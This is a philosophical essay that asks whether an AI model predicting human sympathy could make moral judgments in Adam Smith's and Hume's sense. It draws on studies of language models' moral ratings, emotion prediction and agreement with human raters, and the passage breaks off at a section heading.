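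Hume says experience teaches people to correct their feelings in this way, or at least to correct their language when the feelings are too stubborn to change. He concedes that the passions often don't follow the corrections, but says the corrections "are alone regarded" when people pronounce on degrees of virtue and vice.

Sayre-McCord notes that Smith and Hume differ on whether someone can approve without feeling approval. In Smith's theory, a man who isn't laughing but knows that he normally would does approve of the people laughing. In Hume's theory, someone who doesn't feel approval but knows that he would under better conditions only judges that the thing deserves approval. Smith's theory is more useful for defending a judge without feelings, because it lets knowledge of what one would normally feel support approval itself.

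### The case for a judge that never feels

The passer-by approves of the stranger's grief while feeling next to nothing, so approval doesn't require a feeling at the time. He relies on knowing how much sorrow such a loss causes, which he learned by induction, and Smith classes induction as an operation of reason. A sympathy model can learn this too, from records of how people have responded to such losses, and can then compare the stranger's grief with what it has learned. If the passer-by makes a moral judgment this way, the model seems to make one too.

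Most moral judgments in Smith's theory rely on rules in this way. He says they would be "extremely uncertain and precarious" if they depended on immediate feeling, which changes with a person's health and mood, and that our "most solid judgments" are the ones that rules regulate. The model is better placed than the passer-by here, because it has no health or mood to disturb its judgments.

Smith also doesn't require judges to have had the experience in question, or even to be capable of having it. He writes that a man can sympathize with a woman in childbirth, though he cannot conceive of suffering her pains in his own person.

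Bréban and Jaffro quote Smith's remark that many men behave decently all their lives by following the established rules, though they "perhaps, never felt the sentiment" on which others base their approval of them. AdamSmithWorks' *Conscience and Moral Rules in Adam Smith* (2021) gives the example of someone who never feels grateful but, out of respect for the rules of gratitude, treats a benefactor exactly as a grateful person would.

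A critic may answer that such a person does feel reverence for the rule. Bréban and Jaffro argue that rules would have little influence on conduct without what they call deontic emotions, such as reverence for them and fear of the consequences of breaking them. Smith's own example is a man so furious that he would regard his enemy's death as small compensation for a slight provocation. Knowing the rule against revenge is not enough to restrain him, but his awe of it may be. This is a good objection to the idea that knowledge of rules makes people behave well, but it has less force against a judge who has no desire for revenge to restrain.

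### Whether the sympathy must be the judge's own

Smith would not have accepted the conclusion. He introduces the joke and the stranger to show that even in these cases "our approbation is ultimately founded upon a sympathy". If he means only that sympathy must play a part somewhere in the history of the judgment, the model meets the requirement, because its figure for the death of a father comes from the responses of many people who did grieve or feel pity. But Smith explains the joke by saying that *we* would heartily join in the laughter on most occasions, which suggests that the sympathy has to belong to the person who approves.

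A more serious problem is that the condition doesn't hold for the model. The passer-by would sympathize if he considered the case fully, but no amount of analysis would make the model sympathize. He has a capacity for sympathy that he isn't using at the moment, whereas the model lacks that capacity and can only describe it in other people.

Smith's conditions change a person's attention or mood but not his capacity for feeling. A defender might propose a different condition, that the model would sympathize if it had human feelings. That may be true, but it is equally true of any inanimate object. The example of childbirth doesn't help the defender either. The man cannot undergo the woman's pains himself, but he does feel something when he imagines her situation.

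Smith's remark that he judges "of your resentment by my resentment" also counts against the model. It comes only a few paragraphs after his example of the stranger, so "my resentment" has to include what he is disposed to feel as well as what he feels at that moment. The nurse at the end of her double shift therefore still qualifies as a judge, unlike the model, which has no disposition to feel resentment.

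As a general claim about judging, however, the remark is too strong. Smith says in the same sentence that he judges "of your sight by my sight". But a nearsighted optometrist can use a letter chart to establish that a patient sees better than she does. Smith could reply that she knows what the chart measures only because she can see. If she were blind, that would be a reason to doubt her understanding of the test, but it wouldn't make her results less accurate.

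Hume's account leads to a similar result. He says that approval "proceeds entirely from a moral taste", and a corrected judgment about Brutus is still about what "we" would feel if we were close to him. A system without such feelings could reach the same verdict by working out what people would feel, but it would not be correcting a response of its own.

### Sayre-McCord's reading

Sayre-McCord's *Sentiments and Spectators* interprets Smith's theory in a way that seems to exclude the model at once. On this reading, approval reflects what one actually feels after imagining oneself in the other person's situation, not what one believes one would feel there.

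The distinction explains how people can find a feeling understandable and still disapprove of it. Suppose a colleague shows the clerk a forged message in which the manager calls him a thief. Onlookers who know about the forgery may realize that they would be furious with the manager if they believed what the clerk believes. But when they imagine his position while knowing the truth, they don't share his fury, and they consider it misplaced. A sympathy model that predicted what people would feel in the clerk's position would get this case wrong. It has to predict what informed onlookers feel when they imagine being in his position.

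The reading is convincing for the forged message but doesn't fit the case of the bereaved stranger. The passer-by hasn't imagined himself in the stranger's place, and he has almost no feeling that his approval could reflect. If only actual feelings counted, he would strongly disapprove of the stranger's grief, because Smith says that a person whose feeling bears no proportion to another's "cannot avoid disapproving". Yet Smith thinks the passer-by cannot fail to approve.

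Sayre-McCord writes in his 2014 essay that Smith's view "needs some adjustment" for such cases, and that people also approve when they observe that they *would* be in sympathy if they fully considered the circumstances. This adjustment preserves the reading's main claim, that the feelings that count are the ones that come from imagining the case, but it doesn't require the judge to have them yet.

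So a belief about a feeling can be enough for approval, provided that the feeling would be the judge's own. By this standard the passer-by can approve and the model cannot, but the difference between them is rather narrow, since both may have the same evidence and reach the same verdict.

### Three rules for approval

The difference is easier to examine if one writes the alternatives as rules. Since Smith doesn't expect a spectator's feeling to match the sufferer's exactly, each rule should allow some tolerance. Let *p* be the strength of the other person's passion and *t* the tolerance. The judge approves if:

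- **Actual feeling:** |*p* − *f*| ≤ *t*, where *f* is what the judge feels now.
- **Conditional feeling:** |*p* − *c*| ≤ *t*, where *c* is what the judge would feel if she considered the case fully.
- **Modeled feeling:** |*p* − *m*| ≤ *t*, where *m* is a model's estimate of what impartial people would feel.

A sharp cutoff simplifies Smith, for whom disapproval grows with the disproportion, but it shows where the rules differ. In this example, the tolerance is 1 and the judge is too distracted to feel anything about the mocked clerk, so *f* is 0. If she considered the case fully, she would reach 5, as impartial people do. The model estimates 5.3. The first two rows of the table give the results when the clerk's resentment is 8 and after it has fallen to 5. In the last row, a borderline case, the passion is 6 and the true response is again 5, but the model estimates 4.8.

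| Passion | Actual feeling | Conditional feeling | Modeled feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Difference 8: disapprove | Difference 3: disapprove | Difference 2.7: disapprove |
| 5 | Difference 5: disapprove | Difference 0: approve | Difference 0.3: approve |
| 6 | Difference 6: disapprove | Difference 1: approve | Difference 1.2: disapprove |

Judging by actual feeling gives the worst results. A distracted judge who did so would condemn any resentment above 1 and approve of a clerk who didn't mind the mockery at all. A judge following any of the three rules would condemn the resentment at 8, but the distracted judge would do so only because she isn't paying attention.

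The modeled rule agrees with the conditional one in the first two rows, even though the estimate is off by 0.3. In the borderline case, a smaller error of 0.2 reverses the verdict. Whether an error changes the verdict depends on how far the true difference lies from the tolerance. At 8 the true difference is 3, which exceeds the tolerance by 2, so an error of 0.3 can't change the verdict. At 6 the true difference equals the tolerance, so any underestimate changes the verdict to disapproval, though an overestimate of 0.2 would not have changed it. If the model's errors never exceed 0.3 and the true response is 5, its verdict can be wrong only for passions between roughly 5.7 and 6.3, or between 3.7 and 4.3. A grievance officer would be wise to treat verdicts in those ranges as undecided.

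Human judges who use the conditional rule face the same difficulty. The distracted judge can't observe the 5 either, so she infers it from experience and might also put it at 4.8. But she can then imagine the scene properly and find out what she feels. The model has no response of its own, so somebody has to check its estimate by asking people who do.

It also matters whose reactions the model learns from. The model is supposed to estimate what impartial people feel when they give a case their full attention, but many of those reactions may come from people in a hurry. A model that reproduced the reactions of passers-by could put the proper sympathy for the bereaved stranger at 1, repeating the indifference that Smith's general rules are meant to correct.

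The conditional rule also has a weakness, because its verdict depends on what the judge is like. A callous judge might consider the clerk's case fully and still reach only 2. She would disapprove of the clerk even at 5, because the difference is 3, while the model's estimate of 5.3 would lead to approval. Smith's standard is the response of an informed and impartial spectator, so the model's verdict would be right and the judge's wrong. The conditional rule better describes how people approve, but the modeled rule can come closer to the standard that makes their approval correct.

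### Cases unlike past ones

The passer-by and the model both do well with the stranger because the death of a father is a familiar misfortune. How well learned rules work in unfamiliar cases depends partly on the virtue. In a passage highlighted by AdamSmithWorks, Smith calls the rules of prudence, charity, generosity, gratitude and friendship "loose and inaccurate", with many exceptions. He considers the rules of justice exact and compares them to the rules of grammar, while he compares the others to critics' advice on writing elegantly. If the manager withholds wages he owes the clerk, even by some new method, an exact rule covers the case. But no rule determines how much the clerk owes a colleague who covered for him through a long illness.

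The existing rules don't settle every case. Suppose the manager never mocks the clerk but runs a secret betting pool on the date when he will give up and resign. Everybody is friendly to the clerk's face, and he never finds out. The rule against humiliating people in public doesn't clearly apply, and people usually regard a small office bet as harmless. Someone who hears about the pool can imagine being the clerk and may resent it on his behalf. Her response is new evidence about what the rule should be, as the first witness's horror was for the rule against murder.

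The model has to estimate the response from cases that partly resemble this one, such as bets, secrets and jokes at someone's expense. It may well get the answer right, since it only needs the features that moved people in those cases to move them in a similar way here. But if the combination of features arouses a response that none of the earlier cases suggests, the model cannot learn it until people have reacted. Smith's claim that the "first perceptions" of right and wrong come from feeling matters most in cases like this.

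Feeling is not always a good guide to new cases either. Smith says that if the furious man had never considered revenge before, he would have thought it "quite just and proper" and believed that every impartial spectator would agree. Someone who had lost money in the betting pool might find the pool harmless for equally bad reasons. Extending the rules requires responses from people who know the facts and have no stake in them. A grievance officer who doubts the model's estimate could describe the pool to twenty such people, ask them to imagine being the clerk, and compare their answers with the model's.

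## How accurately a system can model human sympathy

When the grievance officer checks the model's estimate against the answers of twenty people, she could ask them what the clerk felt, or what they feel on his behalf once they know the facts and imagine being in his place. Smith's theory requires the second answer, and in some of his examples the two differ greatly.

### The feeling to predict

People can sympathize with feelings that the other person does not have, as with Smith's cheerful madman. To pity him, onlookers have to imagine losing their reason while still using it to judge the loss, which Smith concedes "perhaps is impossible". Nobody has been in that position, so nobody can report what it is like. A sick infant feels only the discomfort of the moment, but its mother adds her own awareness of its helplessness and her fear of what may follow. People go further with the dead and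 imagine themselves lying in the cold grave, forgotten by their friends. Smith says they do this by lodging "our own living souls in their inanimated bodies". AdamSmithWorks' *The Psychological and Normative Framework of TMS* (2020) highlights Smith's term for such cases, "illusive sympathy".

A system trained on what sufferers say they feel would get all of these cases wrong. It would count the madman as happy and have no data from the dead. The training answers have to come from onlookers, even when their feelings rest on an illusion. For example, if an undertaker tells jokes over an open coffin, a system might correctly infer that a corpse cannot be humiliated, but wrongly predict that no spectator will feel resentment on the corpse's behalf.

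Hume's account of sympathy makes these cases harder to explain. In the *Treatise*, an onlooker infers a passion from its outward signs, and the idea of the passion becomes so lively that it turns into the passion itself. Hume compares people to strings tuned to the same pitch, where the motion of one passes to the rest. An onlooker of this kind would catch the madman's good cheer. Hume does notice exceptions, such as people blushing for fools who feel no shame, and he attributes them to the influence of general rules on the imagination. Because a certain situation usually brings a certain passion, the onlooker feels it even when the other person doesn't. A sympathy model does something rather similar, except that Hume's onlooker feels the passion.

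Smith admits that some passions seem to pass from one person to another at a glance, since a smiling face cheers everybody who sees it. But he thinks the smile does this by suggesting that something good has happened to the person. Until onlookers know what it was, their sympathy is "always extremely imperfect", and the first thing they ask a weeping stranger is what happened to him. Anger doesn't spread this way, because it draws attention to its target, whose side the onlookers may prefer to take. If Smith is right, an account of what happened in the office should help a sympathy model more than a video of the clerk's face afterward.

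### Simulation and theory

Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1980s about how people work out what others think and feel. Robert Gordon, Jane Heal and Alvin Goldman defended simulation, in which people imagine another person's circumstances and respond to them with the same mental processes they use in their own lives. Their opponents held that people apply a theory, a stock of generalizations such as "people who are mocked in public usually feel humiliated". Similarly, a cook can judge whether guests will find the soup too salty by tasting it, or by weighing the salt and checking her notes on which soups earlier guests sent back.

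The simulationists disagree about what the method involves. Goldman thinks the predictor has to recognize the state he ends up in and then attribute it to the other person. Gordon thinks the predictor can imagine *being* the other person, without having to recognize his own state. Heal's argument is mainly about thinking. To predict what somebody will conclude from some evidence, one has to think about the evidence oneself, because no manageable theory lists everything that bears on everything else. It isn't obvious that this carries over to feelings. A system might think through the clerk's situation well enough to simulate his reasoning in Heal's sense, yet have no resentment of its own with which to simulate his feelings.

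Smith's spectator simulates other people's feelings by imagining himself in their situation. The sympathy model has no feelings of its own, so it has to predict sympathy from generalizations about people. These needn't be crude, because a large model stores what it has learned in billions of numbers, which can capture regularities much finer than any a person could write down as a rule.

A system that predicts sympathy from records of past cases may fail with new ones, whereas people can imagine themselves in an unfamiliar situation and notice how they feel. But this kind of simulation also fails in some cases, because the imagination leaves things out. To show this, the philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols used an experiment in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. People who imagine making the choice don't predict this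 tendency, though they should if they were running the same process as the shoppers. It would be obvious from the shop's sales records.

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) make this worry more specific in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*. Because a language model learns from text, they expect it to respond well to inputs worded like its training data, but nothing guarantees that it will do so when the meaning is new. They also cite a proof by Iris van Rooij and colleagues that nobody can feasibly find, from observations alone, a model that responds as humans do to every possible input. Any model found this way must therefore fail on some inputs.

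The proof matters less here than it may seem, because human onlookers also misjudge one another in some cases. It also doesn't locate the failures, so the secret betting pool may or may not be among them. The argument about text is more useful because it identifies the cases to check, which are those worded like familiar ones but with a different meaning.

### Familiar cases and altered ones

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5, a language model from OpenAI, rate 464 short moral scenarios from earlier psychology studies, ranging from yelling at a waiter to seriously harming someone. Schröder and colleagues report that the model's ratings and the human averages had a correlation of .95, where 1 would mean that the two rise and fall exactly in step. The result encouraged some researchers to consider replacing human participants.

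A high correlation is not enough for Smith's purposes. If people resent three offenses at strengths of 1, 3 and 5, and a model predicts 2, 6 and 10, the correlation is perfect. But a clerk who resented the third offense at 8 would look restrained next to the model's 10, even though the proper level is 5. There is a similar pattern in the data of Schröder and colleagues, who reused 30 of the scenarios with a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The correlation between the ratings of people and GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, was .99, but the model's average was closer to the end of the scale than the human average on 29 of the 30 scenarios. People rated copying a classmate's exam answers at −2.24 on average, while the model rated it at −3.80.

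In the main experiment, the researchers changed a word or two in each scenario, sometimes a single letter, to give it a different meaning while keeping most of its wording. They recruited 400 Americans, kept the 374 who passed an attention check, and randomly gave each of them either the original scenarios or the altered ones. Four models rated both sets ten times. The table shows average ratings before and after four of the changes.

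| Change to the scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Executing → laying off a squad of surrendering troops | −2.49 → 0.04 | −4.00 → −3.61 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

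Human ratings moved by 2.20 points on average, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.75 for GPT-3.5. Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, came somewhat closer to the human figure, at 1.18. Other researchers had trained a version of Llama, called Centaur, on about 10 million more human responses from 160 psychology experiments, but this made almost no difference, as its ratings moved by 1.25.

Some of the altered scenarios are silly, such as one about closing an elevator door on an elderly mosquito. A model might reasonably read that as a typing error, although the instructions warned against this. But GPT-4o-mini did just as badly on the scenario about the prisoners, which isn't silly. The result is less clear for the two better models, Llama and Centaur. The researchers tested whether these models' responses to the two versions were more closely related than people's were, and the difference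 was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All four models were old by late 2026, and Schröder and colleagues note that larger models make fewer mistakes with negations and opposites, so the experiment is now more valuable as a method than as a measurement of current systems.

A model of sympathy also has to give consistent ratings when a case is reworded without changing its meaning. Newer models do this moderately well. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), whose models include GPT-5.4 and Qwen-3.7-Max, rephrased a random fifth of its moral dilemmas in two ways. Depending on the model, the most frequent rating was the same in all three wordings for 50 to 75 percent of the dilemmas. Each model's ranking of the dilemmas hardly changed, with a rank correlation of at least .87. So a grievance officer could trust such a model to identify the worse of two insults, but its exact rating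 of either might depend on how the complaint was worded.

### Predicting feelings and motives

Moral ratings measure sympathy only indirectly, because a person can call something unethical without feeling much. Tests of emotional intelligence deal with emotions directly. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The models averaged 81 percent, compared with 56 percent for the people in the test designers' original trials.

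In two of the five tests, the test-taker chooses the emotion a person is most likely to feel. In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options for Alfonso's emotion are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. In the other three tests, the test-taker picks the best way to handle an emotion, either one's own or somebody else's. None of the tests covers what an impartial onlooker would feel, so even a perfect score would only show that a system can predict the clerk's 8, not the onlooker's 5.

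The test designers took the correct answers from experts or from theories of emotion, not from anybody who had been in Alfonso's position. A model that beats people by 25 percentage points therefore agrees with those experts or theories more often than people do, and it may have been trained on the theories. It may also have memorized answers, since complete question lists for some of the tests are publicly available. But ChatGPT-4 has learned more than a list of answers, because it can write sound new questions. When Schlegel and colleagues had it do so, 467 people who took both versions found them about equally difficult, and separate raters judged 88 percent of the new scenarios not to be very similar to any original.

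Smith's spectator also considers the feelings of the person who acts, since propriety depends on them. Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether mentioning those feelings changes a model's judgment of the action. They took 4,678 contested situations from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly. GPT-5.1 produced two variants of each, adding a positive emotion to one and a negative emotion to the other. In the variants of "I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet", the parent did this "feeling relief" or "feeling sadness". Seven models rated how acceptable each version was on a scale from 1 to 7.

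Positive emotions mostly raised the ratings and negative ones mostly lowered them. Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, moved the most, by +1.21 and −1.15. The strongest models moved much less. GPT-5.1 shifted by +0.12 and −0.24, and Gemini-3-Flash by −0.12 and −0.17.

A second set of scenarios tested whether the effect could lead models to rate a clearly unreasonable claim above a reasonable one. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it's your anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. With an emotion added, some models did rate the unreasonable claims higher. Llama-3.1-8B did so most often, in up to 20 percent of the groups of scenarios, compared with 3 or 4 percent for GPT-5.1.

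A shift can be justified. An impartial spectator may well think worse of a father who enjoys cutting his daughter off than of one who is saddened by it. But the small models tended to shift the other way, as if the pleasantness of the word had spread to the action. That looks more like a crude form of contagion than like imagining the father's situation. Remorse was an exception, raising acceptability in the models as it did for all the human raters.

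Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts that the models do. Their evidence is thin. Four people rated 100 of the situations, and their average rating rose by 0.20 when a positive emotion was added and by 0.25 when a negative one was. The individual changes for negative emotions ranged from a drop of 0.26 to a rise of 0.85. Saim and Jiang also instructed the models to consider how much the added emotion changed the acceptability, which probably enlarged the effect. We can safely say that the small models overreacted, but four raters are too few to establish how far GPT-5.1 is from people in general.

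Judging the manager also requires a view of his motives, and models from late 2026 seem too charitable about motives. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, used a story about a doctor who discovers that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never took place. The doctor either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic, the authorities or the press. In two earlier studies, 125 and 742 people had rated twelve statements about the doctor's motives on a six-point scale. Wu and Shi put the same statements to four Claude models, Fable 5.1 and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, and simulated 200 respondents for each version of the story.

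When the doctor reported the fraud, all four models rated his concern for others higher than people did, by 0.59 to 1.59 points. They rated his self-interest lower, by 0.10 to 1.46 points, and his desire to harm the colleague lower, by 0.08 to 1.71. The favorable ratings didn't extend to every doctor, at least in Gemma 4 12B, a smaller Google model that the study examined in more detail. Gemma rated a doctor who kept quiet below the human average on every motive, including the good ones.

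Gemma also completed a sentence about why the employee in a similar story acted as he did. It mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass his colleagues in at most 1 percent of its answers, whereas 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people mentioned one. After the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge, Gemma's figure rose to between 55 and 93 percent. So the model can attribute malice to a character when the story supplies a reason for it, but rarely does so otherwise.

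Wu and Shi examined Gemma's internal activity to find where the difference arises. They trained simple detectors, called linear probes, to recognize each motive there, and put the probes' readings and the model's ratings on a common scale, where 1 corresponds to texts that state the motive outright and 0 to texts that state its opposite. For the wish to do harm, the readings and ratings were both low and did not differ reliably, so the ratings did not leave out a suspicion present in the internal activity. When the doctor reported the fraud to the clinic, the reading for the sense of duty was 0.69 and the rating was 1.18, so the model rated the doctor's sense of duty higher than it had represented it internally.

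A model can misestimate resentment if it assigns different probabilities to the possible motives than onlookers do. Suppose an office doesn't know why a manager humiliated a clerk. Onlookers would feel resentment at 5 if he did it for fun and at 0 if he was trying to stop a payment to a swindler, and they weight these figures by how likely they think each motive is. If they think it 80 percent likely that he did it for fun, their resentment is 4. A model that puts the chance at 50 percent will predict 2.5, even if its figures for each motive are exactly right.

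### The model's own verdict

In most of these studies, the researchers asked the model the same question as the human participants and compared the answers. A sympathy model should instead predict what people would say. Someone who votes differently from all her neighbors may still be excellent at predicting their votes, and a model might likewise predict other people's judgments accurately even when its own are unusual.

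The difference matters because companies deliberately shape their chatbots' verdicts. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared four models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (2025). The models gave more altruistic answers than people did where self-interest conflicted with the common good. In the moral dilemmas, they favored doing nothing more strongly than people did, a tendency known as omission bias. Two further studies, with 474 and 491 participants, confirmed this bias and found that most of the models, unlike people, also leaned toward "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

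*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that a fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version trained as a chatbot had both biases. The other two had neither: one had only learned to predict text, and the other, Centaur, had learned to predict how participants in experiments behave. So the biases probably come from training a model to be a good assistant, and a company that wants a sympathy model might do better to start from a model without that training.

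The format of the answer causes trouble as well. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that answers could change when the options were called "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, worked out how to separate such effects from the judgment itself. The method asks about the same action in two ways, "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?", so that endorsing the action takes a "yes" in one case and a "no" in the other. Let *p*₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when this takes a "yes", and *p*₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

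*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1 and *b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋,

where *z* estimates how far the model favors the action and *b* how far it is drawn to the word "yes". If a model endorses the action 80 percent of the time in the first form and 60 percent in the second, *z* is 0.4 and *b* is 0.2. It moderately favors the action and has a slight liking for "yes".

Huang ran 1.35 million trials on ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Every configuration had some bias of this general kind. In the ordinary format, with "yes" printed first, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a *b* of −0.91, close to the extreme of −1. On average, it almost always endorsed an action when doing so required answering "no" and almost never when it required answering "yes". Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting had only small biases, but other recent models had large ones that the simple comparison didn't reveal.

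The models' answers were much more consistent when Huang asked for a rating instead of a yes or no. Across 24 equivalent ways of asking, the ratings of a dilemma typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. The decisions the models stated in free text also agreed well with the ratings. This suits the grievance officer, who needs a figure for the onlookers' resentment rather than a yes or no.

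### When people disagree

The forum that Saim and Jiang used also provides good evidence on disagreement, because many strangers judge each story there. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 dilemmas from the forum, with 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. They had each model judge a dilemma as many times as people had, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts between the model and people.

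The GPT models were off by 25 percentage points on average, and a panel of different models did slightly better at 22. They did well when nearly everyone agreed, but when people split almost evenly, the average error rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. Telling the models to answer as forum members of a certain age and gender didn't help.

Part of this increase is arithmetic. A model that gives the same answer every time will be off by 5 percentage points when 95 percent of people share that answer, and by 50 when half of them do. In the hardest cases, the models often did give the same answer every time, usually "acceptable". They seem to have learned which answer most people give better than they learned how many people give it. They also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared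 with 35.2 percent for people. When Russo and colleagues told a model which values to weigh, sampling them from those people raise on the topic, its agreement with the human distribution improved by 64.3 percent, so changing the prompt can recover some of the missing disagreement.

Comparing a system's verdicts with the majority's hides differences in the reasons behind them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority of human annotators in 88.3 to 88.9 percent of cases, about as often as the annotators agreed with one another (88.1 percent). But the models and the annotators based their verdicts on different moral grounds. This may not matter when a system reports a verdict on a familiar case, but it matters more in new cases, where two judges who have always agreed for different reasons can disagree.

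### Average opinion and the impartial response

Smith's standard is what a well-informed person with no stake would feel. A model can accurately predict the average opinion without predicting what such a person would feel. The Reddit commenters partly meet the standard because they are strangers to the quarrel, but they have heard only the narrator's side. Smith would also want them to take some time before judging.

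In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed at Stanford in the 1980s, a representative group answers questions, studies balanced material, discusses it, and answers again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) explains that the aim is to learn what the public would think with the time and resources to consider an issue properly. Average opinions often change substantially, so a model that perfectly predicted the first set of answers could still be far from the second.

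*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested models against a real poll of this kind. In 2017, a panel in South Korea considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors at Shin-Kori. The panelists gave their opinions at the start, after presentations and study materials, and after a three-day session. For each model, the researchers built 498 artificial panelists from real panelists' survey records, gave them summaries of the arguments, and had them debate. The artificial panels reproduced neither the real panel's initial opinions nor how they changed. Debating didn't consistently bring them closer to the real panel than having each member reflect alone.

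This comes closest to testing informed opinion, but it doesn't test sympathy. The question was about energy policy, and people who pay electricity bills have a stake in the answer. The table shows how close each human comparison comes to Smith's spectator.

| Study | Who supplied the answers | No personal stake | Well informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schröder and colleagues | Online participants | Yes | One sentence per case |
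| Schlegel and colleagues | Experts and theories of emotion | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Saim and Jiang | Four annotators | Yes | One sentence per case |
| Wu and Shi | Participants in earlier studies | Some imagined it happening on their own team | A short story |
| Russo and colleagues | Forum commenters | Mostly | One side's account |
| *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* | A national panel | No | Yes |

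None of these studies tested whether a model can predict what informed and disinterested people feel after imagining themselves in the position of each person involved. The high scores come from the rows where people knew least, and the models did badly in the one study where people were well informed.

Designers might try to get around this by describing the impartial spectator to a model and asking it to judge as that person would. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, tested something similar. They had small models read about a real dispute and a fictional character, and judge the dispute as the character would. In one dispute, a fire chief had let his crew keep the wood from trees they cut down, and the character valued both strict public ethics and forgiveness for honest mistakes. The correct answer to whether the chief should be punished was therefore "ambiguous", but a model answered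 yes. Extra training raised one model's score from 58.8 to 62.8 out of 100. Larger models may do much better on this test, where the character's description determines the correct answer. But describing the impartial spectator as informed, fair and humane doesn't determine whether the clerk deserves a 5 or a 6.

*Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that a language model might, in principle, behave more like an impartial chooser than a human can, because it has no fixed material position of its own. The comparison is to the philosopher John Rawls's chooser, who picks principles for a society without knowing what place he will have in it. But a model that lacks a position can still predict the responses of people who have one. If most accounts of office disputes in its training data come from the employees, its estimates may lean toward employees, even though it has no stake in the disputes.

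A direct test would be laborious, but it is clear how to run one. Researchers would give the full file on a dispute, including both sides' accounts, to people with no connection to it. They would ask these people to imagine being each party in turn and rate the resentment they then feel. The model would predict the ratings without seeing them. Some cases should be altered versions of familiar ones, as in the work of Schröder and colleagues, and some should be as unusual as the betting pool.

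Checking a model's accuracy requires ratings from many people. In the study by Schröder and colleagues, individual ratings of the altered scenarios mostly had a standard deviation of around 2 points. If ratings of resentment vary as much, the average of *n* people's ratings has a standard error of 2/√*n*, or about 0.45 for the grievance officer's twenty people. With so few people, she couldn't distinguish a model that is off by 0.3 from one that is exactly right. She would need 400 people for each case to bring the standard error down to 0.1.

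## Whether a judge without feelings understands right and wrong

Suppose a sympathy model passes such a test, and its predictions always come very close to what informed, disinterested people feel. The company then sets it up to print "That was wrong" whenever it predicts that such people would resent what someone did. The grievance officer finds this sentence in the file on the mocked clerk. The sentence may be accurate without being a moral judgment. A Catholic can say "You mustn't eat meat on Good Friday" out of conviction, but a guidebook can print the same words as advice to tourists.

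### A color-blind person with a spectrometer

Suppose a woman who has only ever seen shades of gray sorts paint samples for a living. Her spectrometer measures how much light a sample reflects at each wavelength. She also needs a table that converts these readings into the colors people see, because two paints can reflect quite different mixtures of wavelengths and still look the same to people with normal vision. The standard tables go back to experiments in the 1920s, in which people with normal color vision matched colored lights. With the table, she separates red from green as well as anyone.

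She knows that a sample is red, that it stays red in a dark cupboard, and that people who see colors find red more like orange than like green. But she doesn't know what red looks like, and she needed help from people who do to draw up the table. The sympathy model is in much the same position, since it has learned from people's responses which acts arouse resentment but has never felt resentment itself.

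McDowell and Wiggins compare values with colors for a different reason. Nobody can fully explain redness without mentioning how red things look, whereas a blind person can define a square. Yet a tomato is still red in a closed refrigerator, and people can be wrong about its color. If values are similar, they depend on human responses but are still there for people to notice or miss. Cuneo (2001), in *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, summarizes McDowell's proposal as the view that moral qualities are dispositions "to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents".

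The word "merited" has no counterpart for color. If people with normal eyesight see a sample as green in daylight, nobody argues that it doesn't deserve to look green. But even if everyone in the clerk's office agrees that outsiders disapprove of the mockery, someone can still say that the outsiders are too harsh, because people in this office tease those they like. The others can then give reasons for or against this.

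Millgram's *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint* raises a related difficulty. Painting a red object green changes how people see it, and the object is then green. If values were like colors, changing how people see an act should likewise change its value. But a manager who mocks someone so charmingly that everybody laughs has not made the mockery kind. Adam Smith could answer that an informed spectator would recognize the mockery despite the charm. That is a good answer, but it requires much more of the spectator than the normal eyesight and daylight needed to judge color.

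The paint sorter only has to match the verdicts of normal viewers, but a moral judge also has to argue about whether the usual response is right. The sympathy model can do some of this, since it can predict how much less resentment disinterested people would feel if they learned about the teasing. If someone then asks whether they *should* feel that much less, the model can only predict how people would answer.

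### Moral words in inverted commas

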